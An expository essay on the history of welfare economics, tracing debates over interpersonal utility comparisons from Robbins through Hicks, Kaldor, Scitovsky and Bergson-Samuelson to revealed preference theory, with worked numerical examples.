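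Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* uses Robbins's 1938 article to show that he did not call comparisons between people meaningless or want to exclude them from policy. The philosopher Hilary Putnam expressed the more common view in 2002, when he wrote that Robbins had persuaded "the entire economics profession" that such comparisons are "meaningless". Putnam suggested that citizens could agree democratically that $1,000 matters more to a hungry person than to Bill Gates. He thought this answered Robbins, but Robbins could have accepted such an agreement as a basis for policy. The hostile reviews also show that Robbins had not persuaded the entire profession.

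Robbins tended to treat his critics as having misunderstood him. Some had, but Scarantino argues that many understood him. They knew they were free to give advice, but they wanted to give it with the authority of science, and Robbins denied that they could.

Governments meanwhile kept progressive taxes and national insurance, which are hard to justify without comparing people's satisfaction. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, divides economists into three groups to explain how they could accept such policies while rejecting comparisons in theory. The first group regarded comparisons as value judgments and would not base policy on them, the second regarded them as value judgments but accepted them for policy, and the third regarded them as part of scientific economics. By his own account in 1938, Robbins was in the second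 group, although people usually remember him as the leader of the first.

### Does the doubt stop where Robbins wanted?

The contrast between the two disputes depends on treating A's report of A's own preferences as good evidence. But observers who ask A for this report are already learning about another mind, and they have to trust that A is honest and knows what A wants. Anyone who thinks science cannot learn about other minds should doubt this report too.

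Robbins answered that observers who distrust A can watch A choose. This settles the question if "A prefers n to m" means only that A would take n, but Robbins usually meant more than that. He denied being a behaviourist and counted introspection as evidence. If a blood test measures only blood, however, then watching A choose reveals only a choice. To infer what A prefers, observers have to rely on their own experience that when they freely pick one thing over another, they usually prefer it. The same kind of reasoning suggests that a person with a broken leg is suffering more than a person with a mild itch.

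Terence Hutchison, who brought Karl Popper's test of falsifiability into economics, raised a related objection in 1938. He argued that economists could define a comparison of utilities by how people react to stimuli, which anyone can observe. Introspection, by contrast, gives evidence that nobody else can check. By this standard, a comparison between people could be more scientific than some of the evidence Robbins accepted.

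Robbins can still reply that A puts n and m on a single scale when choosing between them, whereas no ordinary purchase puts A's satisfaction and B's on a single scale. We can compare the two by reasoning from our own case only if other people are made much as we are, and the visitor who boasts of his caste denies this. Hutchison's definition has a similar weakness, because the visitor could accept every observation about how people react and still insist that the reactions of his caste express stronger feelings.

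But the visitor's claim requires an enormous difference in feeling between people whose bodies and behaviour may give no other sign of it. Scientists ordinarily set such a claim aside for lack of evidence, without refuting it. Robbins asked for a refutation, which is a very strict standard. Fraser made much the same complaint in 1932, writing that all social relations are "shot through with ultimate uncertainties of this kind" and that economists cannot expect deductive certainty about them.

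The argument for redistribution doesn't require people to have exactly equal capacities for satisfaction either. In the invented figures used earlier, a transfer from a person with £500 to a person with £100 takes 2 units of satisfaction from the first and gives 8 to the second, so it raises the total unless the richer person feels everything at least four times as strongly. An economist may have good reason to doubt a fourfold difference without being able to show that the two people are alike. Smaller gaps in income leave less room for error. If £100 moves from a person with £400 to a person with £200, the first loses 4 units and the second gains 6, so the total doesn't rise if the richer person feels things even one and a half times as strongly. Rough comparisons can therefore support transfers from the very rich to the very poor, but they are much less useful for setting tax rates on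 middle incomes. Even this conclusion depends on the sizes assigned to each person's satisfaction, which riskless choices cannot confirm.

People compare their own wants with other people's whether or not a science can verify the comparison, and Levy and Peart base a different complaint on this. They argue that the move to ordinal utility removed sympathy and the expectation of reciprocity from economic theory, and that decades of experiments have shown the theory is worse without them. Robbins's argument gave economists no reason to remove them, because it concerned only what an economist can establish and left open what buyers and sellers may feel.

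### Is an untestable claim a value judgment?

Robbins argued both that nobody can test a comparison between two people's satisfaction and that such a comparison is a value judgment, but he did not keep the two arguments apart. Mongin points out that a comparison could be factual and still untestable. For example, if someone had a dream a thousand years ago and never told anyone, we cannot find out what it was about. But it was about something in particular, and a guess at what that was is not a value judgment.

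Robbins moved from one argument to the other in two sentences. He wrote that a comparison "involves an element of conventional valuation" and then, "Hence it is essentially normative". In the 1935 preface he dropped the word "conventional" and called comparisons judgments of value. Scarantino criticises him for blurring the distinction between conventions and value judgments. Many conventions have nothing to do with ethics. Ralph Souter, one of the early critics, replied that every science, including pure mathematics, ultimately rests on conventions. Robbins wrote in the same preface that estimates of national income depend on conventional assumptions, and he wanted economists to make more of them.

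The caste example shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The visitor might mean that members of his caste feel ten times as much, which is a claim about their minds. He might instead mean that their feelings count for ten times as much, which is a claim about value that he could make even if everybody felt the same amount. Two satisfactions can be equally large without anyone thinking them equally valuable, so Robbins moved from the first kind of claim to the second when he wrote that we do not regard people's satisfactions from similar means as "equally valuable".

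A better version of his argument would say that the comparison is factual but evidence does not settle it. People therefore have to decide what to assume, and their reasons may be ethical or practical. Robbins said something close to this in a footnote. He wrote that being told he was only as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour filled him "with indignation", but he was willing to accept that it is *convenient* to assume so, and he firmly believed that modern societies which assume anything else are unstable. On this version, the value judgment is the decision to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and "the poor person gains more than the rich person loses" is still a factual claim that might be true or false.

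Even this version may not put comparisons outside science. Scarantino takes up an argument by the philosopher Carl Hempel about how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. For example, the evidence that employers pay women less than equally qualified men for similar work will never be conclusive, so economists have to decide when it is strong enough. That may depend on whether it would be worse to accept the hypothesis when it is false or to reject it when it is true. If a value judgment of this kind made a claim unscientific, much of the economics that bears on policy would be unscientific too. Scarantino leaves the dispute between Robbins and his critics open. Hempel's argument supports the critics only if there is some evidence to weigh, and Robbins denied that there was any for comparisons.

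The confusion also affected later work by Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor, another member of Robbins's seminar, who looked for a test of policies that would avoid comparing people's satisfaction. According to Scarantino, they wrongly assumed that such a test would be free of value judgments. Robbins had treated comparisons as only one of the value judgments in welfare economics, and his separate point about "ought" applies whether or not anyone makes them.

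### Progress or a change of questions?

Cooter and Rappoport, in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* (1984), argue that the profession changed the questions it asked. Cannan had defined economics as the study of the causes of material welfare, and Robbins redefined it as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Many economists later described this history instead as scientific progress, in which Robbins and the ordinalists exposed a mistake that their successors stopped making.

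Under Cannan's definition, Bowley's survey of poverty in four towns is evidence about welfare, and an economist can use it to compare groups of people without knowing their mental states. An economist who follows Robbins's definition studies how people use scarce means, and needs only each person's own ranking. Cooter and Rappoport conclude that comparing people did not make the older school's work unscientific, because that school studied a different subject and accepted more kinds of evidence.

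Their thesis fits welfare economics better than price theory. Pareto, Hicks and Allen answered the old question of what determines how much people buy, and they needed fewer assumptions than Jevons had. That was progress by anyone's standard. Robbins proved nothing comparable about welfare. He adopted a standard of evidence under which the old question about rich and poor had no scientific answer, and his definition of economics made that question easier to drop.

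Cooter and Rappoport also claimed that the older welfare economics was no more or less normative than the economics that replaced it. The economist Ian Little disputed their account in 1985, citing his earlier view that we can recognise value judgments by their emotive language, which influences people instead of just describing facts. Cooter and Rappoport answered that a theory's persuasive force comes from its whole framework, which directs attention to some objects and away from others, and that individual words have meaning only within such a framework. Pieter Hennipman published further criticism in 1988, and Rappoport replied.

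In *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*, Davis (1990) argues that both sides made the same mistake. If a theory is normative just because it selects what to study, every theory is normative and calling one normative is uninformative. He thinks both sides had inherited emotivism, since both equated the normative with the persuasive. In his view, the real change in the 1930s was that economists came to believe nobody can be objectively right about values. He adds that philosophers had largely abandoned emotivism by the early 1950s, but economists hardly noticed.

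A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic*, the book that made emotivism famous in English, came out in 1936, four years after the *Essay*, so it cannot explain why Robbins wrote the *Essay*. Robbins credited the separation of facts from values to the sociologist Max Weber. Ayer's book may help to explain why later economists found the *Essay* persuasive.

Davis separates merely debatable assumptions, such as that people always want more, from claims about what is good for people. One such claim is that a person is better off in one situation than in another if and only if they prefer it. Neither Pareto's proof nor Robbins's argument establishes this claim, and by Robbins's own rule it could not be a finding of economic science.

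## How did "preferred" come to mean "better off"?

Hicks (1939) equated being better off with getting what one prefers in a bracketed phrase. While explaining in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* how other people's wants limit what any one person can have, he wrote of "an improvement in his position (an upward movement on his scale of preferences)". Five years earlier, he and Allen had used such scales only to work out what people buy. Now he used them to judge whether a person's position had improved, and he gave no separate argument for doing so.

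### From explaining to judging

Hicks agreed with Robbins that economists cannot compare different people's satisfactions. Shortly before 1939, he would also have agreed that they have no scientific basis for recommending policies. But by 1939 he found that conclusion "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept", and he feared that it would become an excuse for avoiding live issues and lead to "the euthanasia of our science". His solution was roughly as follows.

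1. Economists already describe people as having scales of preferences and doing as well by them as circumstances allow.
2. An economic system is therefore a means to an end, and the end is the satisfaction of those people's wants.
3. Anyone who studies a means can ask how well it works. Geologists compare rocks that natural forces laid down, but archaeologists compare flint tools that people made for a purpose, and can ask which tool does the job better.
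4. Economists can therefore ask whether a different arrangement would satisfy people's wants better.

The comparison with flint tools supports only a limited conclusion. An archaeologist can find that one blade cuts hide better than another without believing that cutting hide did anyone any good. An economist can likewise find that a change gives people more of what they want, but calling them better off adds the claim that getting it is good for them. Hicks seems to have noticed the difference. He wrote that a change which benefits some people and harms nobody increases "economic welfare", then corrected himself with "or better" and wrote that it increases the efficiency of the system as a means of satisfying wants. But in the next paragraph he again wrote about how "well off" each person is.

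The new definition also removed Pigou's distinction between getting what one most wants and getting the most satisfaction. If "better off" just means "higher on one's own scale of preferences", then people who undervalue the future are by definition better off when they get what they want, at least on the scale they had when they chose.

In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel give the usual defence of the definition by asking who, if not individuals themselves, is the best judge of their needs. That is a good reason for a government to hesitate before overruling people. But the best available judge can still be wrong, so the defence supports letting people decide for themselves and does not show that whatever they prefer is better for them. Hicks did not discuss whether it is better for them.

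### Many thermometers

Even if each person's scale shows how well that person is doing, an economist still has to judge the economy as a whole. Hicks compared this to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles and may disagree. He considered three ways to make that overall judgment.

Economists could put aside everyone's scale and use their own idea of what is good for society, but Hicks rejected this as the method of "the prophet and the social reformer". He also rejected combining the readings into one figure, as Marshall, Edgeworth and Pigou had done, because this requires weights and he saw no relevant reason to choose one set over another. He noted that equal weights "are just one possible system of weights like the rest", so an economist who counts everybody equally has still chosen a set of weights.

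The third way, which Hicks adopted, was to look for changes that an economist can judge without weights. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, each judged by their own preferences. The Polish economist Oskar Lange (1942) expressed the idea with lists of utilities, one number for each person. One list is greater than another if at least one of its numbers is higher and none is lower.

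Suppose an economist adds up two people's utilities as a·U₁ + b·U₂, where a and b are positive weights. If U₁ rises and U₂ rises or stays the same, the sum rises whatever the weights are. It still rises if the economist renumbers either person's scale, as long as better options keep higher numbers. But if U₁ rises and U₂ falls, the sum rises when a is large enough compared with b and falls when a is small enough. Pareto improvements are therefore the changes that raise the sum whatever positive weights the economist chooses.

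### Why there are many optima

A *Pareto optimum* is a situation in which no Pareto improvement is possible. Suppose two people each want as much bread as they can get. There are ten loaves, but two go stale in storage and each person gets four. Better storage would allow five loaves each, or six for one and four for the other, and either would be a Pareto improvement. Both are also optima, since neither person could then get more bread without taking it from the other.

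A division of nine loaves and one is an optimum for the same reason, and so is ten and none. But moving from four loaves each to nine and one is not a Pareto improvement, because one person loses three loaves. So moving from a wasteful division to an optimum is not always a Pareto improvement. Hicks accepted that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth.

With more than one good, people can also gain by trading. If one person would accept half a pear for an apple and another would give a whole pear for it, both gain by trading it for three-quarters of a pear. At an optimum no such trades remain, so everyone who consumes both fruits has the same marginal rate of substitution between them. Hicks showed that perfect competition produces this result, since all buyers face the same prices and match their own rates to them. He added that perfect competition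 can still fall short of an optimum, for example because people affect one another in ways that nobody pays for.

Pareto was proud of finding that competition leads to a maximum of this kind. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell replied, as quoted in HET Website's *The Paretian System*, that such a definition makes the result "almost self-evident", and that it does not show that the outcome is satisfactory for society. The bread example supports Wicksell, because if one person starts with nine loaves and the other with one, they have nothing to trade, and the market leaves them at an optimum. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, agreed with Bergson, Lange and Samuelson that this definition of an optimum cannot serve as a guide to social policy.

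The Pareto requirement that nobody loses also leaves economists with almost no real policy they could recommend. Hicks pointed out that under private enterprise any ordinary change in policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Harrod had made this point against Robbins in 1938, using the example of the Corn Laws, British restrictions on grain imports that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. Harrod argued that an economist could say the gain exceeded the loss only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Robbins wrote in 1981 that he would defend repeal by appealing to wider markets and greater "liberty of choice", and would not claim that consumers gained more utility than producers lost.

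Nicholas Kaldor replied to Harrod in a short note in 1939. He argued that an economist need only show that if everyone who suffers from a reform were fully compensated, "the rest of the community will still be better off than before" (quoted in Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*). Kaldor thought that whether the landlords should actually be compensated was a political question on which economists as such could hardly give an opinion.

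Suppose a reform makes one person £100 better off and another £60 worse off. The gainer could then give up £100 and be as well off as before the reform, while the loser would need £60 to be as well off as before. If the gainer paid the loser £70, the gainer would still be £30 ahead and the loser would be £10 ahead. Because such a payment is possible, the reform passes Kaldor's test, even if the gainer pays nothing and the loser stays £60 worse off. If the gainer does make the payment, the reform is also a Pareto improvement.

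Kaldor's test leaves out how rich the gainer and loser are. Suppose the gainer starts with £400 a year and the loser with £100. On the satisfaction scale used earlier to illustrate Pigou's argument, the gainer's extra £100 adds 2 units, while losing £60 takes away about 6 from the poorer person, so total satisfaction falls. If the poorer person gained £100 and the richer one lost £60, total satisfaction would rise. Kaldor's test gives the same result in both cases. Duke University's lecture slides *Welfare Economics* (2023) summarise one complaint about such tests as "sneaking interpersonal comparisons in through the back door".

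This complaint is only partly fair to Kaldor. An economist who says only that the gainer *could* compensate the loser isn't comparing their satisfaction. But an economist who concludes that the country should carry out the reform without compensation has decided that £100 for one person outweighs £60 for the other. A defender of the test can avoid this by leaving the decision to politicians. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concludes that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency, which is narrower than a test of whether society is better off.

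Hicks adopted Kaldor's approach but worried more about the losers. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had usually not paid compensation. He did not think they should always pay it, since that was a question of distribution on which people's interests conflict. But he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some practical way of compensating the losers, and to reject the reform if the taxes that paid for the compensation would reduce production by more than the reform increased it. This test is much stricter than asking whether the gainer could hand over £70 at no cost to anyone.

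In 1941 Hicks also argued that if a society follows the test consistently, people who lose from one reform will probably gain from others. Little replied that nothing guarantees this. The same people might lose each time, for instance because they live in a declining region or have a skill nobody needs any more. A change might also make the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could compensate the poor, but would not. Little doubted that many people in England would say such a change had increased the community's wealth.

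A change can pass Kaldor's test even when everyone loses, as Lozada (2021) shows for an economy that comes to produce more of every good. Suppose two people each have an apple and a pear. The economy then produces three apples and three pears, but one person gets all the apples and the other gets all the pears. If both people care enough about having both kinds of fruit, both are worse off than before. The change still passes because somebody *could* divide the fruit so that each person has an apple and a pear again, with one of each left over.

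### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a logical flaw in the test. An example with two people, A and B, shows the flaw.

In state S, person A has two apples and person B has one pear. In state T, A has one apple and B has two pears. A would rather have an apple and a pear than two apples, and B would rather have an apple and a pear than two pears.

| Situation | A has | B has |
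|---|---|---|
| S | 2 apples | 1 pear |
| T | 1 apple | 2 pears |
| T, if B gives A a pear | 1 apple and 1 pear | 1 pear |
| S, if A gives B an apple | 1 apple | 1 apple and 1 pear |

Suppose that in S, A has two apples and B has one pear. The economy then moves to T, where A has one apple and B has two pears. In T, B could give A a pear. B would then have one pear, as in S, and A would have an apple and a pear, which A prefers to two apples. B can more than compensate A for the loss, so the move from S to T passes the test.

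Suppose the economy then moves back from T to S. B loses a pear and A gains an apple. But in S, A could give B an apple. B would then have an apple and a pear, which B prefers to the two pears they had in T, and A would have one apple, as in T. So the move from T to S also passes the test. If passing the test made a situation better for society, S and T would each be better than the other.

Suppose that the fruit can't be cut, that A prefers a single apple to a single pear, and that B prefers a single pear to a single apple. Then A and B can't both gain by swapping, even though they have different fruits. In S, B won't swap their only pear for an apple, and in T, A won't swap their only apple for a pear. No other way of sharing out the fruit in either state makes one person better off without hurting the other, so both states are Pareto optima for the fruit available. According to Feldman,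 Scitovsky's own example had this property too.

The contradiction arises because the test allows for hypothetical redistribution in the destination but not in the starting point. To judge the move from S to T, an economist considers every way of sharing out T's fruit but only one way of sharing out S's. To judge the move back, the economist does the opposite.

Scitovsky proposed that economists test the move in both directions and call the new situation better only if the move to it passes and the move back fails. This rules out the contradiction, but it leaves S and T unranked. William Gorman also showed in 1955 that, by Scitovsky's test, one situation can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

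In 1950 Samuelson proposed a stricter test. A new situation is better only if, for every way of sharing out the goods in the old one, some way of sharing out the goods in the new one would leave one person equally well off and everyone else better off. This avoids both problems, but it excludes many ordinary cases in which production of one good rises and production of another falls. Samuelson also showed that a rise in national income, measured at the new prices, does not prove that the new situation passes the test. Economists who gave up Pigou's comparisons between people therefore could not rely on his national dividend either.

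A further problem with adding up money gains and losses is that a positive total does not always prove that the gainer could compensate the loser. In 1974 Robin Boadway considered a move between two ways of dividing the same goods, each of which is a Pareto optimum. The gainer cannot compensate the loser and still come out ahead, because then the first division would not have been a Pareto optimum. Yet if relative prices differ between the two situations, the gainer's gain in money can exceed the loser's loss, for example by £100 to £60. Feldman explains that the sums are consistent in special cases, such as when there is only one good or when relative prices stay the same. They may therefore be adequate for judging a footbridge but not a reform such as the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread.

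The amounts people would pay also depend on how much money they have. Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, suggests that "willingness and ability to pay" would be a more accurate term than "willingness to pay". A change in the distribution of income changes these amounts and, in general, which arrangements count as efficient. Lozada concludes that people with different ethical beliefs about the distribution of income will regard different arrangements as efficient.

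### Putting the weights back

Abram Bergson had taken a different approach a year before Kaldor's note, while a graduate student at Harvard. In *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics* (Bergson, 1938), he introduced what economists now call a social welfare function. His friend and fellow student Paul Samuelson developed it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). According to *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* (Backhouse, 2015), Samuelson's book was a core graduate textbook for decades.

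The Bergson-Samuelson function is usually written

W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ),

where each U is the utility of one person or household and W ranks situations from worse to better for society. W normally rises if one person's utility rises and nobody else's falls, so every Pareto improvement counts as a gain. But W also ranks changes that help some people and hurt others, which the Pareto test can't do. Hicks had rejected weights because he saw no scientific reason to prefer one set to another. Bergson and Samuelson did not claim to have found one. They let somebody supply the ethical judgments, and the economist then worked out which policies followed from them.

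Suppose there are three possible policies and, for the moment, that A's and B's utility numbers are comparable.

| Policy | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 8 | 38 | 240 | 8 |
| Q | 20 | 14 | 34 | 280 | 14 |
| R | 15 | 15 | 30 | 225 | 15 |

None of the policies is a Pareto improvement on another. A utilitarian who adds the utilities chooses P. Someone who multiplies them gives more weight to the person who is doing badly and chooses Q. Someone who follows the rule economists name after the philosopher John Rawls, and considers only the worst-off person, chooses R. An economist can prove that each choice follows from its rule, but economics does not show which rule to use.

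If utility only records an order, an economist may double all of B's numbers in the example without changing anything about B. The sums then become 46, 48 and 45, so the utilitarian switches from P to Q. To keep the original ranking, the economist would have to halve the weight on B's utility. Whoever chooses W therefore has to decide how one person's numbers compare with another's. Robbins said economists could not establish such comparisons, and the Bergson-Samuelson approach includes them explicitly as ethical judgments. Robbins had asked for much the same thing when he told economists to state their assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction.

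In *Paretian Welfare Judgements and Bergsonian Social Choice*, Suzumura (1999) describes the compensation tests and the social welfare function as two schools of the new welfare economics. The compensation school tried to get as far as possible without comparing one person's welfare with another's. The Bergson-Samuelson school accepted that policy advice needs an ethical belief, and asked what followed from it. This second approach makes its ethical assumptions more explicit and avoids Scitovsky's contradiction, since one function ranks all the situations in a single order, but economists can't use it to give advice until somebody supplies the function.

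### The value judgments that remained

Hicks wanted a welfare economics that did not depend on whether the economist was a liberal or a socialist, "a christian or a pagan". Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, separates evaluative statements from actual value judgments, which helps to show how far Hicks succeeded. An economist can report that a reform passes Kaldor's test without approving of the reform or the test. To conclude that the reform makes society better off, the economist has to accept several judgments that a socialist or a Christian could reject:

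- **Each person's preferences determine what is better for that person.** This includes preferences that rest on habit or a mistake.
- **Nothing matters for social welfare except how well people do by their own preferences.** Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, discuss this view under Amartya Sen's name for it, "welfarism", and dispute the belief that economists generally held it. Robbins's appeal to liberty in defence of free trade does not fit it. Bergson's method does not require it either, because a social welfare function in its most general form can depend on anything that someone thinks important.
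- **A change is good if somebody gains and nobody loses, even if the only person who gains is already the richest.** People who think that inequality is bad in itself can disagree.
- **The existing distribution is an acceptable starting point.** If nobody may lose, landowners can block the repeal of a tariff, and slave owners can block the abolition of slavery, unless somebody pays them.
- **A pound counts the same whoever gains or loses it, and it is enough that the gainers could pay compensation.** Only people who recommend reforms on the strength of Kaldor's test without compensation need this judgment. Those who insist on payment avoid it, but they have to accept the existing distribution instead.
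- **Some people's preferences count and others' do not.** Hicks wrote of every individual in the economic system, but people not yet born have no purchases from which an economist could infer their preferences.

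## What does a choice reveal about a preference?

Hicks assumed that people have scales of preferences. Paul Samuelson doubted that economists could justify even the indifference curves that Hicks and Allen had used to replace measurable utility. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson described how economists had dropped one unnecessary assumption after another from the theory of demand, including the assumption that utility can be measured. But he thought that this criticism of assumptions, if economists applied it consistently, "turns back on itself and cuts deeply". If we cannot learn by introspection how utility behaves, it is hard to see how we could learn that way how the ratio of two marginal utilities behaves.

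Samuelson asked what reason there was to believe that the marginal rate of substitution increases, other than that the assumption leads to plausible demand curves. If there is no other reason, the explanation is circular, because economists infer the shape of indifference curves from what people buy and then use that shape to explain what people buy. He concluded that even the most modern analysis showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start from purchases alone.

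### The weak axiom

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods, x, when another bundle, y, would have cost no more, economists now say that the shopper has *revealed* a preference for x over y. Samuelson's *weak axiom* is the assumption that a person who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x.

In symbols, let p¹ be the prices at which the person buys bundle x¹, and p² the prices at which they buy a different bundle, x². Write p¹·x² for what x² would cost at prices p¹. The weak axiom is then

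if p¹·x² ≤ p¹·x¹, then p²·x¹ > p²·x².

So if x² was within reach when the person bought x¹, then x¹ must be out of reach when they buy x².

Suppose that on Monday an apple costs 1 penny and a pear costs 2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | 2 apples and 4 pears cost | 4 apples and 2 pears cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

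A person buys 2 apples and 4 pears on Monday for 10 pence, when 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost 8. On Tuesday they buy 4 apples and 2 pears for 10 pence, when Monday's bundle would have cost 8. These choices violate the weak axiom, and no stable ranking that places more fruit above less can explain them. On Monday the person could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and spent the remaining 2 pence on another pear, so they must prefer Monday's bundle to 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday they could have bought Monday's bundle and another apple, so they must prefer 4 apples and 2 pears to Monday's bundle.

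Now suppose the person buys 4 apples and 2 pears on Monday and 2 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, spending 8 pence each time. On each day the other bundle would have cost 10 pence, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two, and the purchases are consistent. Someone who ranks bundles by the product xy, as in the earlier example, would make the same purchases with 8 pence a day and find the two bundles equally good. But someone who slightly preferred either bundle to the other could also have made them.

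### Longer chains

The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves three or more. Suppose a person has 2 pence to spend in each of three months.

| Month | Apple | Pear | Plum | The person buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 1 | 3 | one apple |
| February | 3 | 2 | 1 | one pear |
| March | 1 | 3 | 2 | one plum |

In January the person bought an apple when they could have bought a pear. In February they bought a pear when they could have bought a plum, and in March they bought a plum when they could have bought an apple. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because each month the third fruit cost 3 pence, which was more than the person could spend. But the person has revealed a preference for apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples, and no ranking fits all three.

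The Dutch-born economist Hendrik Houthakker ruled out such cases in 1950 with the *strong axiom*, which forbids chains of any length that lead back to their starting point. As the economist Alan Isaac explains in lecture notes, it is easy to see that someone who chooses by a ranking will obey this axiom. Houthakker proved the converse, that if what a person would buy at every set of prices and every income obeys the axiom, then some well-behaved ranking would produce exactly those purchases. According to Peters and Wakker (1996), Jean Ville had reached the result in 1946, and Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that the weak axiom implies the strong one when there are only two goods. David Gale showed in 1960 that this does not hold for more than two goods.

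This is the old problem of small trades that do not fit together, restated so that an economist can check it against receipts. Samuelson had at first dismissed it, writing in 1938 that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem", particularly for people willing to do without utility. That was reasonable for someone who only wanted to describe demand, since the buyer of apples, pears and plums has a definite pattern of purchases even though no ranking explains it.

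Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1959 that the weak axiom should apply to every choice, including choices where prices play no part. This makes the strong axiom unnecessary. Suppose the same person chooses one fruit from an apple, a pear and a plum. Taking the apple contradicts their purchase in March, taking the pear contradicts their purchase in January, and taking the plum contradicts their purchase in February. Amartya Sen later proved that the weak axiom only needs to hold for every choice among two or three options. But a shopper's receipts rarely include such choices, so an economist who has only receipts still needs the strong axiom.

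### Finite records

Houthakker's theorem concerns what a person would buy at all possible prices, which nobody has observed. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed what economists can learn from a finite list of purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that such a list reveals nothing without further assumptions, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Afriat therefore assumed that, for any bundle, some small change would improve it. He then proved that such a ranking fits the list if and only if the list contains no chain that returns to its start and includes at least one purchase where the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper than the one bought. This condition is a version of the strong axiom that allows for ties.

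An equivalent test is to look for a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t, so that for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

The bracket is what the other bundle would have cost minus what the person spent. λₜ can be read as the marginal utility of money at that purchase. For the person who contradicted themselves, the bracket is −2 in both directions. Each bundle would then need to have less utility than the other, which is impossible. For the person who spent 8 pence a day, the bracket is +2 in both directions, so the bundles can have equal utilities, or either can have slightly more.

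Afriat's proof also shows how to build a utility function from the numbers. If the two utilities are equal and both λs are 1, the function ranks bundles by the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. This function and the product xy both fit the purchases, but they rank some bundles differently. The product is the same for 1 apple and 8 pears as for 4 apples and 2 pears, while the new function gives the first bundle 10 and the second 8. A consistent record therefore narrows down a person's ranking but doesn't fully determine it.

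The recipe always produces indifference curves that never bend outwards. Hicks and Allen had assumed, pending evidence to the contrary, that the curves bend inwards everywhere (the increasing marginal rate of substitution), and Samuelson had asked why anyone should believe this. Afriat's theorem implies that purchases at fixed prices can never provide evidence against the part of that assumption that rules out outward bends, because if any ranking of the kind Afriat allowed fits the record, so does one without such bends.

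Consistent receipts may also be weak evidence that a person has a ranking at all. Isaac lists several difficulties, some from Robert Pollak. For example, if someone's income rises much faster than prices change, each year's budget may include everything they could afford the year before, and then nothing they buy can contradict their earlier choices.

### Definition, evidence or summary

Economists have meant at least three things by saying that choices reveal preferences. One is that preference *is* choice: "she prefers coffee to tea" means only that she would take coffee when she could have tea. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this kind of view behaviourism. They contrast it with mentalism, which treats preferences as real states of mind that nobody observes directly, much as physicists treat electrons. Mentalists take choices as evidence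 of preferences, along with other evidence such as what people say. A third view treats a utility function as a compact summary of what a person has chosen and makes no claim about their mind.

The contradictory purchases on Monday and Tuesday mean something different under each view. If choice defines preference, the buyer preferred each bundle to the other and has no coherent ranking. If choice is evidence of preference, the buyer may have a coherent ranking but have misread a price label, or their tastes may have changed overnight. If the utility function is only a summary of choices, no function fits exactly, but one might fit approximately. Afriat later proposed measuring the fit by how much of their budget a buyer would have to be wasting for their choices to be consistent, which in this case is a fifth.

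The definition is attractive because it removes a step of inference that could go wrong. It also fits how some economists describe their work. In their account, according to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, choice comes first and the preference ordering merely represents it. But the definition makes some ordinary preferences meaningless. In a chapter on the *principle of revealed preference* (2008), Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant note that people can prefer one season to another, or have views about what they would do as emperor of Rome, though they will never face the choice. The definition also prevents preferences from explaining choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, observes that a behaviourist who says "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" has said only "I chose it because I chose it". Jevons had accepted much the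 same circularity when he endorsed Bain's "identical proposition" that people choose the greater pleasure.

Treating utility as a summary of past choices avoids these problems as long as nobody uses it to predict new ones, but economists usually do. Beck uses a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. An economist who has watched her only on ordinary days can summarise those choices perfectly with a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea, but will wrongly predict coffee on the day of the meeting. To know when the summary will hold, the economist needs some idea of why she chose coffee.

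Economists could repair the function by treating "tea before a meeting" as a different drink from "tea on an ordinary day". This is sensible here, but if they may always redescribe the options, no choice can violate either axiom, because pears bought on Tuesday can always be counted as a different good from pears bought on Monday. Somebody has to decide which differences matter to the chooser, and the list of purchases doesn't contain that information.

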